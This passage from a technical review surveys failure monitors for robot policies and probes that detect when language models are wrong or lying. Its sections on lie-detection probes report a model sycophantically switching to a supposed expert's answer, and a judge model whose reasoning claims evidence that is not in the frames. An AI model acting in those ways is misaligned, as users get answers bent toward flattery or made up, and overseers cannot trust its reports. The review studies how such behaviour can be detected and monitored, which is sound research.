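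They also varied how far the unseen tasks were from the training tasks. Some involved familiar skills, some combined familiar parts in a new way, and some required a skill, such as stacking, that was missing from the training data. Their own detector, VLA-TuG, resembles SAFE-LSTM, but its training data leave out everything after the mistake. The Mahalanobis score compares a rollout's distance from past successes with its distance from past failures. Each cell gives the result on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks.

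| Withheld from training | SAFE-LSTM | Mahalanobis | ActProbe | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks | 0.65 → 0.40 | 0.70 → 0.31 | 0.13 → 0.23 | 0.68 → 0.40 |
| Combinations of familiar parts | 0.65 → 0.41 | 0.64 → 0.22 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.67 → 0.47 |
| Whole skills | 0.63 → 0.30 | 0.71 → 0.16 | 0.20 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.39 |
| Single tasks, real arm | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.43 → 0.20 | not tested | 0.48 → 0.26 |

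These numbers are much worse than the AUROCs in SAFE's own tests, even allowing for the different scale. When whole skills are withheld, the Mahalanobis score is the best of the four on seen tasks but worse than random on the withheld skills. Such a detector has mostly memorised where the failures of particular tasks lie. VLA-TuG scores roughly twice as high as random on new skills, so something transfers, but on the real arm even VLA-TuG was only slightly better than random on the withheld tasks.

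Podolinsky and colleagues suspect that training on whole rollouts teaches a detector what failed attempts look like rather than what leads up to them. VLA-TuG's results partly support this. VLA-TuG is no better than SAFE-LSTM on single new tasks, but its lead grows as the tasks become less familiar. Early detection also got worse when the researchers changed only the labels. *FailureSpot* (2026) similarly labels every moment of a rollout, with failure starting when the robot stops making meaningful progress.

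Surprisingly, ActProbe mostly scores below random here, even on tasks it was trained on, although it was the better detector on unseen tasks in its developers' tests. One possible reason is timing. If the robot makes a mistake and then makes large, hasty corrections, ActProbe would detect the failure too late to get credit. In Huang and colleagues' test, an alarm in the first quarter of the rollout would count as a success, and a mistake in the first few seconds could still leave time for one. The two studies also used different tasks and a different version of GR00T. Gemini's marks will contain some errors, and Podolinsky and colleagues gave SAFE activations from inside the network's vision-language part instead of the final layer. I trust the table's comparison between seen and unseen tasks more than its ranking of the detectors.

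### Two signals for two kinds of failure

The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches and raises an alarm if either one does. It needs no examples of failure.

One signal is the Mahalanobis distance between the VLA's final-layer activations and those from its training data. The monitor calculates this distance separately for each position in the chunk and keeps the largest value. The VLA starts from the same random numbers every time, so that changes in the activations reflect the scene rather than chance.

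The other signal is the disagreement between successive plans, much like TCE, but divided by how far the robot is planning to move. If two plans differ by 1 cm and the movement covers 2 cm, the disagreement is 0.5. If the movement covers 20 cm, it is only 0.05. A robot may change its plan once for good reason, so the score moves slowly:

new score = 0.9 × previous score + 0.1 × latest disagreement

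Starting from 0, one disagreement of 1 raises the score to 0.1, while ten in a row raise it to 0.65.

Seligmann and colleagues tested the signals on six real tasks with two VLAs. They scored each signal by its precision (the share of alarms that are right), averaged over different shares of failures caught. Random guessing gives a score equal to the task's failure rate, so scores are comparable only within a task. With π0.5, plan disagreement scored 0.99 on a kitchen task, while activation distance scored 0.62. On a drawer task, activation distance did better, scoring 0.69 to plan disagreement's 0.62.

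Which signal works better depends on how the robot fails. Plan disagreement works well when an unfamiliar situation makes the robot move in rapid jerks. Activation distance works better when the robot repeats the same attempt or falls back on a stock movement unrelated to the scene. Combining them avoids the worst results, but false alarms from either signal count against the combination. On the kitchen task, it scored 0.74, well below plan disagreement alone.

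The method can be reused, but the detector itself arguably does not transfer. Each new VLA needs a pass through its training data, and each task needs some successful rollouts to set the thresholds.

### Is jerky movement a general sign of failure?

Inconsistent plans are likely to precede many failures, because a VLA in a situation unlike its training data may change its plan greatly in response to small changes in the image, whatever the task. This would explain why ActProbe's signals carry over to new tasks and, less well, to a new policy.

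How well STAC, the part of Sentinel that looks for erratic actions, detects failures depends heavily on the policy. STAC samples several action chunks in each cycle and measures how much their distribution shifts between cycles. In *SAFE*'s tests on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.85 with π0-FAST, whose failures mostly consist of unstable actions, but only 0.48 with π0. A faster version that samples one chunk per cycle scored 0.38 on the real arm's unseen tasks, where successful rollouts tended to have less consistent plans than failed ones.

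Freezing is also a problem for this idea, because a frozen arm has small, perfectly consistent plans, so its TCE and ACM are both low. A trained detector could learn that very low values can also indicate failure, but it would then have learned two opposite signs of failure. Yang and colleagues also describe two opposite signs when they argue that a failing agent freezes or becomes erratic. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) offers a way to detect both freezing and endless retries. Its linear probe estimates from the policy's activations how much of the task is done, and the monitor compares this estimate with the progress expected from successful demonstrations. A new task would therefore probably need its own demonstrations.

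A robot can also fail while moving smoothly and consistently. It can pick up the wrong object, put the right object in the wrong place, or work sensibly but too slowly, which are three of the ten types of failure that Podolinsky and colleagues distinguish. In one SimplerEnv rollout, π0 missed its grasp and went on to the placing movement with nothing in the gripper. SAFE raised the alarm there, so activations can contain signs of failure that need not show up as jerky movement.

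Jerky movement is therefore better understood as a sign that the policy has lost its plan. A policy that sticks to a bad plan gives no such sign. A robot that smoothly puts away the wrong cup is in this way more like the chess model than like the robot that dropped the pot. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because both the activations and the actions stay consistent. For such cases, they suggest adding a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is following its instruction.

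## Robot monitors that watch from outside

A recording and the instruction may be enough to judge whether a robot is following the instruction, without access to its policy. Both have the same form for every robot, so an engineer could swap one VLA or arm for another and keep the same monitor. SAFE, by contrast, depends on the activations of one policy.

The theory of the ideal predictor also supports using such a monitor once the attempt is over. The risk h_k(s) depends on the policy and the dynamics only while the outcome is undecided. Once the robot has stopped, the risk is 1 if the final state is in the failure set F and 0 otherwise, and the instruction describes F in words. A monitor that judges finished attempts therefore needs to understand the instruction and recognise the result, while one that warns during the attempt also needs to predict the robot's next actions and their effects.

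Sentinel, introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), combines monitoring from inside and outside the robot's policy. It runs separate detectors for two kinds of failure, erratic behaviour and lack of progress. The inside detector, STAC, checks for erratic behaviour. The outside detector, a vision-language model, checks video for lack of progress, such as a frozen arm that STAC would miss. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, the approach needs neither examples of failure nor training on the particular task. It does need a vision-language model that can judge a task's progress from video.

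### Judging finished attempts

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether such models can at least recognise a failure afterwards. It used 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 recorded on real robots and two in simulators. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally. For most of the others, people made a mistake on purpose or altered a successful recording, which can leave traces that a detector learns to spot instead of the failure.

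Each of 13 detectors received the instruction and the recording (or still frames from it) and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. The researchers averaged balanced accuracy over 13 of the 14 sources, leaving out one that contains only failures. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 0.75. Four other general models scored between 0.53 and 0.69. Two models trained for robot work in general scored 0.61 and 0.54, and five trained specifically to detect robot failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63. All five did worse than every general model except the smallest.

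The averages hide large differences between sources. Gemini scored 0.90 on one and 0.60 on two others, so a judge's score on a single source is weak evidence of how it will do elsewhere. A majority vote of the three best models scored only 0.78.

Newer models may not do much better. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested several of them on four frames from each of 459 attempts, recorded in eight settings that differed in laboratory, robot or camera. Balanced accuracy was 0.79 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.74 for Claude Opus 5.5. The same models scored between 0.92 and 0.93 on one low-cost arm, the SO-101. *RoboJev* used different recordings from FailBench, and more frames might raise the scores, but both found good results in one setting and mediocre results across many.

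### What fine-tuning does to a judge

The obvious way to improve a judge is to train it on labelled robot failures. Navasardyan and colleagues tested whether this had worked by comparing the five specialised detectors with the general models their developers started from.

| Failure detector | Balanced accuracy | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
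| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

None of the five beat its starting model, although the differences for Guardian and FailSense are negligible. Guardian nearly tied because it did much better on two sources that its own developers had created, scoring 0.74 and 0.85 where its starting model scored 0.58 and 0.56. On the other 11 sources, Guardian averaged 0.60 and its starting model averaged 0.64.

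The RoboFAC paper reported an accuracy of 80.6%, which looks far better than 0.514, but almost 80% of the attempts in its test were failures, and the detector labels nearly everything a failure. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, it correctly flagged all 30 failures but also wrongly flagged 28 of the 30 successes. Navasardyan and colleagues calculated that a detector with these error rates would score 81.1% on the original test.

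Chen fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter judge on about 52,600 recordings and compared it with its starting model on identical images. Fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy on the SO-101 arm from 0.881 to 0.952. In unfamiliar settings, balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.794 to 0.782, and AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.890, a difference small enough to be chance.

The loss was much larger in a smaller judge with 4 billion parameters. A fine-tuned model is the original plus a set of learned changes, and Chen could apply those changes at partial strength.

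| Strength of the changes | SO-101 arm | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.840 | 0.726 |
| 50% | 0.868 | 0.690 |
| 75% | 0.893 | 0.641 |
| 100% | 0.891 | 0.614 |

As the changes grew stronger, the judge did worse in unfamiliar settings, and it kept getting worse there after it had stopped improving in familiar ones. Part of the decline comes from the threshold, because AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less steeply in the unfamiliar settings, from 0.820 to 0.750. The larger judge may have avoided most of this decline because Chen penalised it for departing from its starting model's answers on some of the training data. A version trained without the penalty had an AUROC of 0.847 in unfamiliar settings, compared with 0.890 with the penalty, though Chen trained each version only once.

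The fine-tuning results fit the sceptical claim, because the judges learned what failures look like in particular recordings. Hopkins and colleagues report a similar problem with fine-tuned lie detectors. But the best of the starting models transfer reasonably well, even though none had been trained on robot failure. Their general knowledge of objects and instructions seems to transfer better than anything they learn from a collection of failures.

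### The evidence has to be visible

Navasardyan and colleagues argue that a judge's accuracy depends more on what the recording shows than on the robot or the task. Judges do well when the outcome is clear from which object moved, as when the robot picks up an item of the wrong colour. They often miss a grasp that slips or a gripper that closes on nothing. On recordings of contact-heavy assembly, where a part can look inserted without being fully seated, no model passed 0.60 in the main comparison, and the average was 0.52.

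In two sources recorded on Franka arms, for example, Gemini scored 0.89 when the arm moved items between bins and 0.60 when it assembled parts. Of the 67 bin-picking failures, 61 were time-outs, which probably left an item visibly in the wrong bin. But Gemma scored only 0.67 on bin-picking, so visibility alone can't explain Gemini's higher score there.

The evidence for this diagnosis is thin. The researchers checked a small share of the errors by hand, without a fixed protocol, and state that these observations have no statistical support. The assembly recordings may also be hard for other reasons, such as the specialised task board or the small size of the parts.

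Most of the errors they examined came from Gemma, whose reasoning they could read. It tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. In one recording, an apple falls on its way to a bowl and appears in no later frame, but Gemma's reasoning includes the claim that it is clearly visible in the bowl. In another, the grapes seem to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras show them on the table, and Gemma again answered "success". Its reasoning was longer on average for wrong answers (1,868 characters) than for right ones (1,464).

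Other judges may share this bias. Gemini recognised only 12 of 30 staged kitchen failures in the main comparison. RoboFAC has the opposite bias, so one correction would not suit every judge.

If poor evidence is the problem, better images should help. The researchers gave Gemini four frames and the instruction and asked it to draw a rectangle around the area that would show the outcome. They cropped the recording to that rectangle, except for views from moving cameras, and had Gemini judge it as before. Its mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but introduced 160 new errors.

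The largest gain was nearly 11 points, in a simulator with a wide view of the workspace. On the assembly task, the score rose only from 0.567 to 0.591. In a test with Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the cropped image removed most of the gain. Cropping therefore seems to help by removing distractions, not by revealing finer detail. When the judgment depends on whether two surfaces touch, a camera may never record the contact.

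All of these judgments are made after an attempt has finished. They can help an engineer compare policies, filter training data or decide whether a robot should try again, but they come too late to prevent the failure. FailBench also covers only tabletop arms with two-jaw grippers, and only failures in execution, not in planning.

### Scoring an action before the robot takes it

An outside monitor can warn earlier if it also receives the robot's planned actions. These replace part of the policy in the formula for h_k, because they specify what the robot will do over the next few steps. The monitor then needs a model of the dynamics to predict the result, and labelled rollouts to learn which results are bad.

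Liu and colleagues' monitor, ReAP, learns to tell failure from success before it learns the dynamics. A pretrained vision network turns the camera images into features, a smaller network compresses these into a summary z of 256 numbers, and a scoring layer converts z into a risk. The researchers train the smaller network and the scoring layer on successful and failed rollouts, so z comes to contain the information that separates the two.

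They then freeze all of this and train the predictor, which estimates how the next actions A will change z:

predicted z = z + change(view, A)

The same scoring layer turns the predictor's output into a future risk. The predictor is trained both to match the z of the later camera view and to give the right risk. It predicts ten steps ahead for most policies but only one for OpenVLA. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the future risk crosses its threshold.

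In one test with OpenVLA, the current view and the prediction each triggered alarms on the same 41 of 75 failures. The prediction alone caught another 17, including one in which the gripper turned too far during a grasp, and the current view alone caught four. The combined monitor also raised false alarms on 21 of 75 successes. Out of 60 failures with π0, the prediction caught only four that the current view missed.

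Liu and colleagues tested whether the predictor uses the actions by giving it actions from a different rollout of the same task. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665. A predictor trained without actions scored 0.603, but this comparison probably exaggerates the actions' importance, because the part of ReAP that scores only the current view reached 0.744 without them. The combined monitor scored 0.770, so prediction mainly makes the alarms earlier and adds little accuracy.

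ReAP's alarms tend to come before the mistake. Liu and colleagues used a vision-language model to mark roughly when each failure began. Among the failures it caught, ReAP raised its alarm before that point by an average of 8% of the rollout's length with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π0. SAFE-MLP's alarms came after it, by an average of 5% and 2%. As with SAFE's early alarms, some of ReAP's lead time could come from recognising tasks or scenes in which the policy often fails.

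On three tasks withheld from training, ReAP's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 0.677, compared with 0.653 for SAFE-MLP and 0.661 for RND, which detects unfamiliar inputs. ReAP's score varied by 0.07 between training runs, so its small lead is weak evidence that it is better. The thresholds came from successful rollouts of the new tasks, so the test was not fully zero-shot. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the learned summary still depends on how particular tasks look. On the real robot, they trained a separate monitor for each task.

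ReAP did better when the policy changed and the tasks stayed the same. Trained on OpenVLA's rollouts and applied zero-shot to π0's, it scored 0.818, compared with 0.865 for a monitor trained on π0. Trained on π0's rollouts and applied to OpenVLA's, it scored 0.676, compared with 0.770 for a monitor trained on OpenVLA. It kept about 87% of the margin over guessing in the first case and 65% in the second. One would expect this advantage from a monitor that never reads activations.

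### A policy that recovers

In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reverse the order of training. Their monitor, also called Foresight, starts with a network that was pretrained on internet video, and they leave that network unchanged. They first train a predictor on robot rollouts to estimate how the network's description of the scene will change after the planned actions. They then train a detector on successes and failures.

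The detector reads the whole sequence of predictions so far, because the same picture can mean different things at different stages. A cup on the table is normal before the grasp, a sign of failure after the robot tries to lift it, and correct after the robot puts it down. This memory should matter most in long tasks. On household tasks that averaged 8,557 simulation steps, Foresight had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for SAFE-LSTM. On the much shorter LIBERO tasks, SAFE-LSTM scored slightly higher, at 0.91 to Foresight's 0.89.

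Zhang and colleagues then tested detectors on policies they had not been trained on. The last column gives the AUROC of a detector trained on the tested policy.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | AUROC without a change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | 0.64 | 0.90 | not reported |
| π0.5, real arm | ACT, real arm | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
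| SmolVLA, real arm | ACT, real arm | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.79* |
| ACT, real arm | π0.5, real arm | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| π0.5, real arm | SmolVLA, real arm | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

\* This figure is for SmolVLA, the policy used in training. The matching figure for ACT is 0.93, as in the row above.

The first row's balanced accuracy of 0.90 and AUROC of 0.64 can both be right because they are calculated differently. The AUROC uses the highest score in each rollout, while the balanced accuracy uses a threshold that changes over time. If the detector used one fixed threshold, a balanced accuracy of 0.90 would require an AUROC of at least 0.80. A changing threshold helps if normal scores rise and fall during a task, but it might also flag rollouts mainly because they last longer, as failures in LIBERO do. Zhang and colleagues also chose the sensitivity that gave the best balanced accuracy, so the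 AUROC is the safer guide to how well the detector's ranking transferred.

On the real arm, detectors transferred well from π0.5 to ACT but hardly at all from ACT to π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because π0.5 can recover from mistakes. For example, if the task is to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, ACT may fail after missing the lion, whereas π0.5 may pick up the banana and go back for the lion. A detector trained on ACT has learned that a missed lion means failure, so it may raise a false alarm on π0.5.

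This is the same problem as with the cautious and careless agents at the ledge, and the planned actions solve it only for the period they cover. They may show the arm moving towards the banana but not whether it will later return for the lion.

Recovery can't be the whole explanation, because a detector trained on the varied behaviour of π0.5 should also do well on SmolVLA, but its AUROC there was only 0.67. Detectors trained on either of the other policies worked well on ACT, so ACT's failures may be easy to recognise. One of the three tasks also used different objects for ACT than for the other two policies, so the task changed slightly along with the policy.

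### Limits of the predicted future

Monitors that use planned actions are less general than a judge that needs only video and words. Foresight's predictor takes seven numbers per action for the simulated arm in LIBERO and 23 for a mobile household robot, and Zhang and colleagues train a new predictor and detector for each dataset. Therefore, although a camera can film any robot, a monitor of this kind needs new training when the robot's body changes.

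*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes two other monitors that use a world model. One, for two-armed robots, treats the model's uncertainty as a warning. The other, for inspection robots, separates successes, known failures and unfamiliar cases. FAWAM, which also uses a world model, predicts the forces on the robot's gripper and can reveal contact errors that don't show up in the images. This addresses the weakness FailBench found in assembly tasks, but only for robots that can measure force.

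The predictions also have to be right when something is about to go wrong. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, ran robot policies inside seven world models and compared the results with the same policies in a conventional simulator or on a real robot. In one set of tests, they made small changes to a scene, such as moving an object, that sharply changed a policy's success rate. The world models understated the change in success rate in 95.2% of cases.

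These models generate whole attempts, whereas ReAP predicts at most ten steps ahead in its main tests, so its errors have less time to build up. But the same weakness could affect a monitor. If its world model predicts that a grasp will still work after someone has moved the basket, the predicted future risk stays low and the alarm can't go off until the mistake is visible.

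## Predicting when a language model is wrong

A camera can often show that a robot has missed its grasp, but a wrong answer from a language model may look exactly like a right one. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Connecticut can't tell from the words alone whether the model's answer is correct. Many error detectors therefore use the model's activations.

### Training a probe for correctness

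In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) give a model questions with known answers, let it reply freely, and mark each reply right or wrong. They record the activations at one layer and one word of each reply, then train a classifier to predict from these activations whether the reply is right.

The classifier is usually logistic regression, which turns the activations h into a probability:

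P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ · h + b)))

Here θ is the probe's direction and b is a constant. Training searches for the θ and b that minimise the average of

log(1 + exp(−y(θ · h + b)))

where y is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If θ · h + b equals 2, the answer adds 0.13 to the total when it is right and 2.13 when it is wrong, so confident mistakes cost the most. Unlike Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' simple difference of averages, logistic regression can give less weight to activations that vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

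How well a probe predicts errors depends on which word of the reply it is applied to. Earlier probes often used the end of the reply, but Orgad and colleagues found that the signal peaks at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, moving the probe from the last word to the answer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths.

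In these tests, the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Some researchers go further and claim that a model has a general "truth direction", which separates right answers from wrong ones on any subject. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes a probe for correctness that needs only fifty labelled examples, and credits earlier work by Marks and Tegmark with finding a truth direction that carries over between kinds of fact. If one direction worked for all subjects, an engineer could train a detector on trivia, where answers are easy to check, and use it on harder-to-check medical questions.

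Poulis and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the claim. Some studies test whether a probe can detect if a statement given to the model is true, while others test whether it can detect if the model's own answer is right. The second task is harder in one respect. If a model has learned the wrong capital for a country, its activations may mark the wrong city as true, and even a perfect truth direction would then miss the error.

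### One direction or several

Orgad and colleagues tested transfer between ten datasets, which included trivia, maths, common-sense puzzles and film reviews. They scored each probe generously, reversing any AUROC below 0.5 (so 0.3 counted as 0.7), and most scores were above 0.5. But the probes generally did little better than a simple baseline, the model's lowest confidence in any part of its answer. They beat this baseline mainly when transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as two tests of factual recall. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truth.

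The low-confidence baseline is useful to an operator because it needs no training and works to some extent in many tasks, but it is weak at detecting mistakes the model makes consistently. Orgad and colleagues asked a model each question 30 times and trained probes to recognise the pattern of its answers. The probes recognised questions that drew many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but questions that mostly drew the same wrong answer with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67.

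*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) suggests more hopefully that training on varied tasks helps a probe transfer to new ones. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, was 82% accurate on that set and 54% accurate elsewhere, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 types of task, and tested on short factual answers, summaries and sentence completions, three types they had left out of training. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% when they asked the model itself whether the text was correct. Variety mattered much more than quantity, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

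The probe therefore transfers to new tasks, but only partly. The logistic probe reached 79% when its training data also covered the test datasets, and without that data it kept about two-thirds of its margin over guessing. It may also have partly learned to recognise the style of GPT models, because it judged texts prepared in advance and GPT models had written many of the false ones. That shortcut would transfer to any dataset built in the same way.

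Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested probes on the model's own answers, using seven datasets of trivia, reading comprehension, biology and maths. The probes transferred between the trivia sets but mostly failed elsewhere. The researchers also compared the probes' directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was below 0.5 for most pairs.

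Performance still fell substantially when Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. A more complex detector, which chose among 16 small networks, did no better. Even the best weighted sum of the other six tasks' probe directions, chosen with labelled examples from the seventh task, performed worse than a probe trained on that task alone.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues trained on far more types of task than Azizian and colleagues did, which may be necessary for a detector to generalise. They also tested prepared texts, many of which were false in ways a model could recognise, whereas Azizian and colleagues tested the model's own mistakes.

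### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues ran a more controlled set of tests to try to reconcile these results. They used Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model, and averaged its activations over each response. The table gives an example of what counted as false or dishonest in each dataset.

| Dataset | Example labelled false or dishonest |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has four sides |
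| Empirical | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 is less than 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Calling it wrong to give a jury correct information |
| Sycophantic lying | The model drops its own answer for one that a supposed expert prefers |
| Expectation-inverted lying | A true statement, after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest |

For the sycophantic set, the researchers first asked science and maths questions neutrally to find the model's own answer. They then added a biography of an expert user who favoured one option. The model switched to the expert's option in about 8.5% of cases. Each lie had a matching honest example with the same question and biography, except that the expert favoured the answer the model had already given.

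Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any one of the first five kinds also worked well on the other four, and worked to varying degrees on older tests of strategic deception. But they scored only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lie. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them.

The labels help explain the failures, because the seven datasets all use the word "truth" but may not label the same property. In the expectation-inverted set, a true statement counts as dishonest. A probe that detected only literal falsehood should therefore rank statements in reverse there, with an AUROC near 0, and one that detected a mismatch with the prompt should score near 1. A score near 0.55 suggests that the probes had learned neither cleanly. The sycophantic set defines a lie differently again, as a departure from the model's earlier answer that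 pleases the user.

Further training of the model can also weaken transfer. Probes for factual, logical and similar truths detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in Llama-70B before it was trained as a chatbot, and 0.62 afterward. But further training can also help. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to judge truthfulness, the probe they had trained on the original version was about five points more accurate on the new one.

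### Why some probes transfer

Ying and colleagues found that they could account for almost all the differences in transfer by comparing the probes' directions, provided that they measured similarity in the right way. If u is the direction of a probe from another domain and v is the direction of a probe trained on the test domain, their Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

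Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. Without Σ, the similarity is the ordinary cosine. This similarity multiplies by the spread of the data, so directions in which the data hardly vary count for little, whereas the Mahalanobis distance used to detect novel images divides by the spread.

The formula also equals the correlation between the scores the two probes give to the same test examples, which helps explain why it works. If v works well on the new data and u gives nearly the same scores, u must work well too.

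Suppose a model has only two activations. In the new domain, the first averages 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, with a variance of 1 within each group, so its variance across all statements is 1 + 2² = 5. The second has the same average for both groups, so the best probe gives it no weight and v = (1, 0). In the old domain, both activations separated true statements from false ones, the second three times as strongly, so training there gave u = (1, 3).

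The ordinary cosine between u and v is 1/√10, or about 0.32. How well u transfers depends on how much the second activation varies in the new domain, which the ordinary cosine doesn't measure.

| | Second activation steady (variance 0.01) | Second activation noisy (variance 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Mahalanobis cosine | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| AUROC of the old probe | 0.997 | 0.59 |

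In the noisy case, the Mahalanobis cosine is 5 / (√(5 + 9 × 16) × √5) = 0.18. The old probe's scores differ by 4 on average between true and false statements, but their variance within each group is 1 + 9 × 16 = 145. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC is 0.59, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below 4/√(2 × 145) = 0.23.

Across pairs of real datasets, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) later explained why the relationship is nearly linear. As a probe separates the two groups better, its AUROC and its Mahalanobis cosine both rise and then level off at similar rates, so AUROC is roughly 0.5 + 0.56 × Mahalanobis cosine, except near the top of the range. The pattern held for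 three models and 24 datasets, some unrelated to truth. It weakened in simulations where one class was very rare, as failures often are.

Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarities were near zero even between probes that transferred almost perfectly, because the data varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions and the rest added noise. The small cosines that Azizian and colleagues reported are therefore poor evidence that each task needs different information, though this does not affect their direct measurements of failed transfer.

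An operator can't use the Mahalanobis cosine to predict whether a detector will work in a new domain, though, because calculating v requires labelled examples from that domain. Anyone who has those can measure the AUROC directly or train a new probe.

### What failed transfer can and can't prove

The noisy case above has a good general direction, (1, 0), which separates true from false in the old domain and has an AUROC of 0.998 in the new one. Training on the old domain alone misses it because the second activation is more useful there. Failed transfer therefore doesn't prove that no general direction exists, as Ying and colleagues argue in reply to earlier studies.

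But their joint probe may still be a sum of several narrow directions. Suppose that only the first activation separates true from false in one domain, and only the second does in another. If the unused activation is steady within each domain, the direction (1, 1) works in both, but it would fail in a third domain that relied on a third activation. Azizian and colleagues found that training on all seven of their datasets worked about as well as adding up seven separate probes, as we would expect if the joint probe were such a sum. Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions may also be such sums.

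Azizian and colleagues' probes did badly on domains left out of their training data, while Liu and colleagues' probes did moderately well. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples of every kind of truth and lie on which they report its success. For a detector that has to catch an unforeseen kind of error, whether an engineer can find a general direction without examples of that error matters more than whether such a direction exists.

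Ying and colleagues further tested how general the directions are by repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction from the activations. The first direction they found using data from all domains was 85% to 100% accurate in each one. After they removed this and other shared directions, new probes still worked well within their own domain but were mostly near chance in other domains. Another analysis suggested that groups of three to six domains share most of the information. These results suggest that some signals are broad, some are narrow, and many are in between.

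They also tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. They pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along each direction as it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in its preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. Narrow directions increased this preference slightly on average, but the general direction reduced it. The test may have put the general direction at a disadvantage, since it covered only facts and that direction also reflected sycophancy. A detector can work by reading a reliable correlate of the model's behaviour rather than a cause, but there is less reason to expect a correlate to hold in a new setting if it plays no part in producing the answer.

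### Harder statements and different prompts

Even within one subject, transfer can fail when a statement takes more work to check. Poulis and colleagues' probes for simple claims about cities also worked, in the later layers, on claims that joined two facts, but they did much worse on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities.

Training a probe on a version with only two cities did not help. It scored 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city version itself. With two cities, the model can compare two facts without counting, so the two-city probe had probably learned from a different process.

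The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, where a probe trained on sums with one operation did worse on sums with two and worse still on sums with three. Part of the reason may be that the model did not compute whether the harder sums were correct, which would leave the probe nothing to detect. For the hardest sums, the activations for right and wrong answers overlapped even along the direction that best separated them. Harder statements were also longer, and the study did not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of length.

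The wording around a statement also affects probes. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the directions found with the question were nearly perpendicular to those found without it, though the ordinary cosine can exaggerate such differences. Probes trained without the question lost accuracy at some layers when it was added.

Using a question in both training and testing improved transfer, though results on the counting tasks remained poor. A probe trained on sums with two operations had transferred weakly to simple facts, but now scored 0.96 on them. Engineers may therefore be able to improve transfer by asking the model to check each statement in the same way. The largest model tested had about 9 billion parameters, and a model that counts and calculates more easily might give a clearer signal.

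### Failures in runs of many steps

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching the web or editing and testing a program. If a detector could identify early that a run was going to fail, users could stop the run and save much of its cost.

Some apparent transfer across domains may depend on similar tasks in the training data. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a detector that reduces a run to a sequence of behavioural states. After training on three collections of runs, the detector scored 0.765 on a fourth, a set of coding tasks, barely below the 0.780 it reached after training on that set. But the three training collections included another set of coding tasks, and the detector scored 0.682 when that other set was held out for testing instead.

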